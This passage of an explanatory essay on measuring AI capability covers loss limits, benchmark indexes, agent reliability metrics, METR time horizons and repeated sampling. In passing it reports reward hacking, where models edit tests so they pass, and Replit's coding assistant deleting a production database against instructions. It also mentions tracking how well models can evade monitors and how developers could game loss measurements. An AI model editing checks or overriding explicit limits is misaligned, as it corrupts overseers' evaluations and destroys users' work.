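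GPT-4.5 is harder to explain away. It has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Epoch's public index, a large gap given that 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Loss therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order, and a single measure of power should at least rank models correctly. If loss and the index are treated as two abilities, neither model is better at both.

The index may exaggerate o3's lead, because many of its benchmarks have answers that a program can check, which suits reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 may well have been better at some things that benchmarks rarely cover. But anyone who defends loss on these grounds is accepting that there are two abilities, and that a model can be better than another at one and worse at the other.

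The table also supports a weaker claim about loss. OpenAI did not train GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 to reason at length, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A developer who knows a new model's loss can estimate roughly how good it will be with ordinary later training, but not how much further reinforcement learning could improve it.

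The reversal counts only against measures taken before training is finished. It does not rule out all single-number measures, since Kaplan relies on one, the AECI, to make his case.

### When the two trends diverge

Improvements in loss and in capability scores have also sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread by a pseudonymous writer, attributes the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch index to OpenAI's models alone, but the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in that period. In 2026 their loss began to fall steeply, but METR found no matching change in trend in the Epoch index or in its own index.

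In a note on December 5, METR researchers suggested a reason for the mismatch. Models differ both in how well their base model predicts text and in how effectively they use additional output, such as longer chains of reasoning. Using additional output better can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost the same, and the balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Both indexes let models write as much as is useful, so they would reflect either kind of progress. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports.

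If the hypothesis is correct, a model's benchmark performance depends on at least two things that developers can improve separately. One alternative is that the benefits of lower loss take time to appear, because developers first have to work out good later training for the new base model. Pachocki's account of the mathematical breakthroughs suggests another explanation, that the gains came on problems harder than those in most benchmarks.

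### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how quickly models improve when loss stays the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He calculated the loss of each model's base on web text, code and other material, all of it too recent for any of the models to have trained on, and adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens. He then fitted an equation of this form:

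ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the number of points that models with the same loss gain per year. It is estimated at 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so models with the same loss improved 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

The result gives some support to both sides. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variance in the scores, so loss does matter. The three kinds of text gave similar results, which helps answer the objection that OpenAI measured loss only on code, which recent models train on more heavily. But about half of the progress would have continued even if loss had stopped improving. Over two years, a model family with constant loss would gain about 14 points, compared with 27 for the frontier.

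Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies, and adds that this might even be the right amount of slowing. There are two reasons to expect less slowing. Every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the data leave out one-off jumps like the one from GPT-4o to o3, which gained 22 points in about a year at almost the same loss. Developers in the sample were also free to lower their models' loss. Under a limit, they would put more money and talent into other improvements, which would probably speed up the other half of progress.

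### What developers would do under a limit

One of Kaplan's main objections is that a rule restricting only pretraining will lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A flawed environment might reward a model for passing a program's tests even when the model has edited them. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

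A limit on loss alone could also stop the wrong model. With the limit at 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scored higher. This objection applies less to Pachocki's proposal, because it would combine perplexity with other measurements.

Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. Developers usually want a test to make their models look good, but under a limit they would want a high loss. They could raise it without weakening the model by changing how they train the model or format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that occurs in real text, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

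A less extreme trick would also work. A developer could add a nonsense symbol to a model's vocabulary and make the model give it a probability of 1/2 at every step. This halves the probability of every real token, so the loss rises by ln 2, or 0.69, about three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76. The developer could then restore the original model just by setting the software to ignore the symbol. An inspector with access to the model would notice a change this crude, but might miss a slightly unusual choice of training data.

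Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's further concern that companies waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Progress might then resume faster once the limit rose.

### The measures Kaplan would use

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all training is complete, how well it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Epoch index is a candidate for measuring overall capability. These choices reflect what he most wants to prevent, AI improving itself without human oversight. A model that could evade monitors would be dangerous even if its overall score were modest.

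He also wants companies to share their data, and he supports placing outside auditors inside the laboratories to check the figures for models the public can't use. Without such access, outsiders would have to trust the loss a company reports. For example, Anthropic's most capable internal system, which has the lowest loss on the curve Kaplan published, is not a released product.

Loss is worth keeping in the set because it falls whether a model improves through more computing power or better use of it. The older idea of limiting the computing power used in training doesn't account for better methods. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even though some of them advanced the frontier, as better methods had let Anthropic do more with less computing power. Loss is also available as soon as pretraining ends, before a company has spent months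 on later training and found out what the finished model can do.

Using several measures requires a rule for when they diverge, as OpenAI's loss and index scores did in 2026. A weighted total would again require choosing weights, and a developer could offset a worrying result on evading monitors with a low score elsewhere. The stricter option is to set a separate limit for each measure and stop when a model reaches any of them. Regulators would still have to decide where to set each limit, but not how many points on the index equal one point of skill at evading a monitor.

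## Is reliability a different thing from ability?

Benchmark scores, the Epoch index and time horizons all depend on how often a model succeeds. They don't measure whether it fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones.

Suppose two models both average 70% on a test. The erratic model has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. The steady model always succeeds on seven tasks in ten and always fails on the other three. Repeating the test would distinguish them, because only the erratic model would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on the same task.

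Researchers use two measures for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The figure for a whole test is the average over its tasks. With eight attempts at each task, the two models get:

| | Average score | pass@8 | pass^8 |
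|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic model | 70% | over 99.9% | about 6% |
| Steady model | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Which model is better depends on how it is used. The erratic model is better when a verifier can pick out the correct answer, because eight attempts almost always include one. An airline that lets a model issue refunds without checking them would do better with the steady model, and the airline could learn which refunds to leave to its staff.

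Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (models that take actions, such as editing files), uses the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 16.8% of the time. The method is accurate on average over many tasks, but ten runs of a single task are too few to estimate pass^8 reliably.

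Pass^k can also fall sharply while pass@k barely moves. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested three models on tasks that relied on outside services, and randomly disrupted calls to those services with an error or a delay of a few seconds. As the probability of disruption rose from 0 to 60%, pass@3 stayed nearly flat and pass^3 dropped.

Part of this contrast is arithmetic. If a model's success rate on every task falls from 90% to 80%, pass@3 falls from 99.9% to 99.2%, while pass^3 falls from 73% to 51%. The differences between models are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GLM-5-Turbo in good conditions, but its score fell nearly twice as much when the services failed, so the model with the higher initial success rate was not more resilient.

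### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating a task tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants. From these fields the researchers, who work at Princeton University, took four dimensions of reliability and divided them into twelve metrics:

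| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same use of time and money |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | faults in its tools; changes in data formats and interfaces; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
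| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | how often it breaks rules; how serious the violations are |

Each robustness metric is the agent's success rate in the changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 60% to 54% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.9.

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score combines the two and is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If the steady model correctly predicts which tasks it can do, it can report 100% confidence on those and 0% on the rest, which scores 1. The erratic model does best by reporting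 70% every time, which scores 0.79.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a medium violation on 10% of tasks therefore scores 0.95.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, though Rabanser and colleagues say some uses may call for different weights. They leave out safety because an average would hide rare disasters, and they suggest treating it as a minimum requirement. Reliability raises the same problem as power as a whole, because an agent can improve on one part of it and get worse on another.

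*Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines reliability more narrowly, as consistent performance over time and across repetitions, and treats robustness as a separate property.

The broader definition covers several well-known failures. In July 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A New York City chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Each incident would count as an ordinary failure in a success rate. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have exposed both weaknesses before release, although they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards.

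### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. They ran the models as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. The original set had 50 airline tasks, but they left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

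Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of its data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

Over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusion.

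The individual metrics moved in different directions. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

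Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, that consistency of outcomes ranged from 30% to 75%. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones from the same family. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways.

Another possible reason is the formula for consistency of outcomes, which divides the variance of each task's five results by p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeeded. When every result is either a success or a failure, this ratio is the same for any mix of the two. A task with four successes therefore scores the same as a task with one, and only tasks with five successes or five failures get full marks. The score is essentially a count of the tasks on which all five runs have the same result.

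A weak model that fails a hard task in all five attempts gets full marks for consistency on that task, while a better model that succeeds in three of the five does not. Greater ability can lower the consistency score, so this probably accounts for some of the gap between accuracy and reliability. For a buyer who wants consistent success, pass^k is a better measure because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

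The researchers meant their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but this one depends on accuracy near the top of the scale. The erratic model's five runs would all agree on about 17% of tasks. If its success rate rose to 95% on every task, they would all agree on 77%.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks the next token, may also have affected the comparison. The researchers set it to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer this setting and ran with their developers' defaults. Newer models may therefore have varied more for reasons unrelated to their design.

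Rabanser and colleagues give reasons why they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they made it before running the experiments. Reliability might also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, because users may tolerate failures on 1% of tasks even if nobody can predict which ones. The researchers think unsupervised high-stakes work would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that.

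They also question whether progress is really slow. A straight line through their scores reaches perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that forecast because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Because the study tested models from 2024 and 2025, it is better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than of how reliable agents are at the end of 2026.

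### A half-life for AI agents

Time horizons provide newer data, because METR estimates them for an 80% success rate as well as for 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule that connects the two. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays:

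P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life.

One reason to expect such a pattern is that a long task is a chain of steps, and failing at any one can ruin the result. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two. This is also why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily keep going for a second day and finish a task twice as long.

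To find the horizon for any other success rate p, set the formula equal to p and solve for t:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(1/2)

For p = 80%, this gives 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For a model at the 27-hour maximum that Kinniment and colleagues reported, Ord's rule predicts:

| Success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
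| 99% | 1/69 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 2.3 minutes |

By this rule, a model that succeeds on half its attempts at programming jobs that take a person more than three working days would be 99% reliable only on jobs that take a person less than half an hour.

Ord tested the rule on METR's first set of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the data were. The rule fitted the results about as well as METR's S-shaped curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

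### Failures become rarer as a task goes on

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more general formula from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life rule. When k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and usually close to 0.6.

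When k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 4.1 hours and a 99% horizon of about 84 seconds.

The METR estimates for several models fit this version much better:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Half-life prediction for 80% | Prediction for 80% with k = 0.6 |
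|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 10 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 39 min | 18 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 53 min | 53 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 1 h 50 min | 52 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 h 9 min | at least 2 h 25 min |

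These estimates come from METR's second, larger set of tasks, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures differ from those Ord used. All six measured 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life rule predicts. The last four models are a fair test of the newer formula because METR published its estimates for them after Hamilton's analysis. The 80% horizon ranges from 0.10 to 0.26 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 27-hour 50% horizon might have an 80% horizon of 2.6 to 7 hours.

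If an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, that might mean the hardest part comes early. But it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of sixteen-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life fitted to the 45% figure would predict only 4% at sixteen hours. The agent's failure rate appears to fall, even though it is constant on every task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

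This pattern is stronger in people, with k at about 0.37. In METR's first study, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. If their failure rate had been constant, their success rate at twelve hours would have been 0.4%. (Ord's 2025 essay gives 6.25%, but that doesn't follow from his rule.) People may be better than agents at correcting early mistakes, or the pattern may simply come from combining results from people of different skill.

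If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, these values of k would make the person more reliable on long tasks and less reliable on short ones. On a task eight times as long as the horizon, the person would succeed 22% of the time and the agent 9%. On a task one-eighth as long as the horizon, the person would succeed 73% of the time and the agent 82%. METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

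The data can't determine the horizon for very high success rates. According to Ord, METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If errors in the instructions made 2% of tasks at every length impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

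### Do the 50% and 80% horizons grow together?

Someone could argue that reliability is just ability on harder tasks, because a model is erratic only on tasks near the limit of what it can do. On this view, as the model's ability grows, it becomes consistent on those tasks and erratic only on harder ones. Similarly, children learning to add make occasional mistakes with two-digit numbers, then stop making them when they move on to three digits.

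If this is right, the 80% horizon should grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon, and one number per model would predict its success rate at every task length. If the 80% horizon grew more slowly, the length of tasks that models can sometimes complete would be growing faster than the length they can complete reliably.

METR's original data supported the one-number view. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Ord pointed out that because the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, tasks that models could do half the time would be doable 80% of the time two doublings later. That would take 14 months at the old pace, or about 7 months if both horizons now double every 3.6 months. Hamilton's analysis also supports this view, since k changed little over the years while horizons grew enormously.

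Some models from late 2025 and early 2026 seemed to break the pattern. On METR's first set of tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, though Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's. Ord expected k to explain the difference and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was about the same as for other models. In the table above, Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so which model ranks higher depends on the success rate used.

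These exceptions could be noise. The confidence interval Cotra gives for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon includes Gemini's. The apparent trend also depends heavily on the last model in the comparison. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 12-fold and the 80% horizon only 7-fold. Claude Mythos Preview came two months later, and growth from 3.7 Sonnet to that model was at least 16-fold at 50% and about 19-fold at 80%. The evidence for a lasting split is therefore weak.

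Even a real change in the ratio might come from the tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

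This affects the comparison because the 80% horizon is shorter and passes through the flat stretch later. While a model's 80% horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability lengthens it a great deal, but past 30 minutes the same gain adds much less. The two horizons could therefore grow at different rates for a while even if only ability were changing.

### Chance failures and impossible tasks

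Equal growth would also not prove that models had become more consistent. A model could have an 80% horizon of one hour because it has an 80% chance of completing each one-hour task, or because it succeeds every time on 80% of those tasks and fails every time on the others.

Real models can be closer to the steady kind. In METR's tests near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of solving each task on each run, it would have solved only about 1.6% of them in all six runs. Assuming even odds on the tasks with mixed results, its pass^6, the share of tasks solved in all six runs, was about 34%.

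Most of GPT-5's failures near its horizon therefore depended on the task rather than on luck. This helps a user who can find out in advance which tasks GPT-5 can do, but neither horizon shows which tasks those are. The result also weakens Ord's explanation of failure as a series of independent risks, at least for GPT-5, because equally risky steps would produce far more tasks on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

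Success rates can also fall in real work because nobody has checked beforehand that each task is possible. Naam uses a projection of METR's trend that gave the best model in September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Such short horizons don't necessarily mean that the models are erratic. If 15% of requests at a company are impossible as written, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it has to succeed on all the others. Impossible requests affect an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one, so researchers can learn little about consistency from comparing 80% horizons across workplaces and test suites unless they also repeat each task.

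METR's data are fair evidence that, on tasks a program can score, models become more dependable at a given task length as their ability grows. The data don't show the same for other parts of reliability. A time horizon counts an unfinished file and a deleted database as the same failure, and it doesn't include what the model reported about its own work. On GAIA, models became more accurate, but most of them got worse at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. A newer, more accurate model could therefore be harder to supervise for someone who has to decide which answers to check.

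## Can speed and many copies make up for lower quality?

A model that often fails can still be useful if it is fast or cheap enough to run repeatedly. If extra speed or attempts could always make up for lower quality, the substitution claim would hold for these abilities, and a single number could measure them all.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a system could greatly exceed people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, just as people can do work that no other animal can.

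According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this chapter, Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in direct reach (the tasks they can do themselves) but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a speed superintelligence might do a thousand years of research in one year and use the results to design a better mind.

This argument works only if the starting system is already good enough to do the research. A chimpanzee's mind running a million times faster would presumably never design a computer. The argument also sets no limit on how long it takes to turn speed and copies into quality, so it doesn't show that such a system could give a hospital a diagnosis it needs this afternoon.

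The guide adds that a fast system can probably do anything a comparable group can, but a group can't do everything a fast system can, because it has to split the task and spend effort on communication. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the usual time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups benefit from varied knowledge, though a single fast system could also try varied approaches one after another.

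The history of science provides some evidence on how far numbers can make up for lower quality. In the comments below the guide, PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. If so, thousands of times as many scientists produced roughly the same number of significant advances.

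PhilGoetz blamed a shortage of attention, since scientists can't read most of what other scientists publish. Others replied that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. One of them had published a simple experiment on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and found each later experiment much harder than the one before. If copies of an AI model shared their memories, they might avoid the shortage of attention, but they would still face harder problems.

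### Scale or sophistication on a fixed budget

In an essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders use speed, scale, scope and sophistication to explain where AI can replace people without being more accurate. They argue that it is enough for AI to be good and fast, or adequate and scalable. A person with the right tools can sharpen a blurry photograph, but not every frame of a video in time for someone to watch it. A marketer can guess which advertisement a customer will like, but not for every user of every website.

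In these examples, speed or scale makes up for ordinary quality because a lack of speed or scale had held the job back. They don't help when the obstacle is something else. Schneier and Sanders suggest this may be why many customer service chatbots are unpopular. Companies choose them because they can serve any number of customers, but the chatbots often get in the way of people who want a problem solved.

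The trade-off between scale and sophistication is about how to divide a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose a company has 10,000 units of computing per minute. It can give 10,000 customers one unit each, or 100 customers 100 units each. The better choice depends on how much an answer improves when a model uses 100 times as much computing on it. Developers mostly use the extra computing for longer reasoning and more attempts.

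### Longer reasoning

A setting called reasoning effort controls how many intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers. Each step can build on earlier ones, so a longer chain gives the model more opportunity to do calculations with many stages and correct mistakes. Longer chains usually take more time and cost the user more money.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, provides a detailed measurement. An agent sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but no rules and no stated goal, so it has to work out both by playing. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model at six levels of effort with two kinds of software around it:

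| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The standard setup keeps only the notes the model selects. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

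With the standard setup, going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score and cut the cost by about a third. Thinking more about each move probably saved money because the model then needed fewer moves. ARC Prize observes that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. Extra reasoning can therefore shorten the whole task even though each step takes longer.

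More reasoning did not always raise the score, however. The model scored twice as high with no reasoning as it did at low effort, and ARC Prize does not explain why. With the adapted setup, the model scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, so effort made little difference.

A higher-quality model can also save its users time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight.

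A newer model may be both faster and more successful than an older one. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A user of either model may still have to choose between a quick answer and a better one.

### A hundred attempts at a 1% chance

A user can make many attempts at once instead of making one attempt longer. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success, called pass@100, is therefore about 63%.

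| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

A model that succeeds on only 1% of attempts, but can be run 500 times, can do as well as a model that succeeds 99% of the time, provided that a verifier can find the right answer. A program's tests or a proof checker can sometimes do this in seconds. Without a verifier, the user has no way to choose among the answers, and picking one at random gives a 1% chance of being right, the same as a single attempt.

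Choosing the most common answer can help when correct answers agree with each other and wrong ones are scattered. But if 1% of attempts give the correct answer and 5% make the same mistake, the mistake will usually be the most common answer, and more attempts will make that more likely.

Even a good verifier makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a small share of the wrong ones. When the model is right 1% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls quickly:

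| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a model is right once in a hundred attempts and the verifier misjudges one answer in a hundred, half of the accepted answers will be wrong. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the answers the same verifier accepts will be correct. A weaker model therefore needs a much stricter verifier to be equally reliable.

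Checking also takes time. At a 1% success rate, a person has to check 100 attempts on average to find one that works. If each check takes 15 minutes, that adds up to 25 hours, so anyone who could do the job in ten hours would finish sooner without the model. At a 50% success rate, checking would take half an hour on average.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses both kinds of exchange. It tackles ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few worked examples and must apply the same rule to a new picture. Several agents independently write and test programs that carry out the rule, and a refiner then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers. The worked examples are an imperfect verifier, because a program can reproduce every example and still have the wrong rule. The system scored 87.22% with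 a downloadable model on four modest graphics cards, within a twelve-hour limit.

### Why copies of one model fail together

The figure of 63% assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others. Copies of one model are not independent. They share the same weights, learned from the same text and rewards, and their answers to the same question differ only because tokens are chosen at random. If the training text contains a common misconception about a drug, most copies are likely to repeat it.

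The value of extra attempts also depends on how a model's chances of success are spread across problems. A model with a 1% chance on every problem will solve about 63% of them if it gets 100 attempts at each. If it instead has a 10% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the rest, its average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each problem will solve only about 10% of them. A model that gives the same answer every time gains nothing from extra attempts.

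Real results lie between these extremes. In METR's tests near GPT-5's time horizon, the model had mixed results on a third of the tasks. Extra attempts would clearly help with those, raising the share of all tasks solved from about half to two-thirds. With a hundred attempts, the model might also solve some of the tasks it failed in all six runs, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails six times in a row 74% of the time.

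Shared mistakes also limit how much a user gains from averaging. Suppose a city asks n copies of a model to estimate the cost of a bridge, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 100 copies, the effective number of independent copies is about 2 if the correlation is 0.5, and about 9 if it is 0.1. However many copies the city runs, this number never exceeds 1 divided by the correlation.

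Users can reduce the correlation between attempts by changing the instructions, the tools or the model. Training that narrows the range of a model's answers increases the correlation, because more attempts then repeat each other.

### One model, several scores

The GPT-6 Astra table lists twelve scores for one model, from 17.5% to 99.9%. Each score measures the model together with its software, level of effort and budget.

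OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the software matters so much. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. The software also deleted the oldest part of the history when it grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

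In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the same model's score on those games to 95.35% without changing the model. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. It also reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort level and kept the better result, so some of the gain came from making extra attempts and using the game's own score to choose between them.

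The gap remains large for newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores:

| Model | Standard setup | Developer's adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

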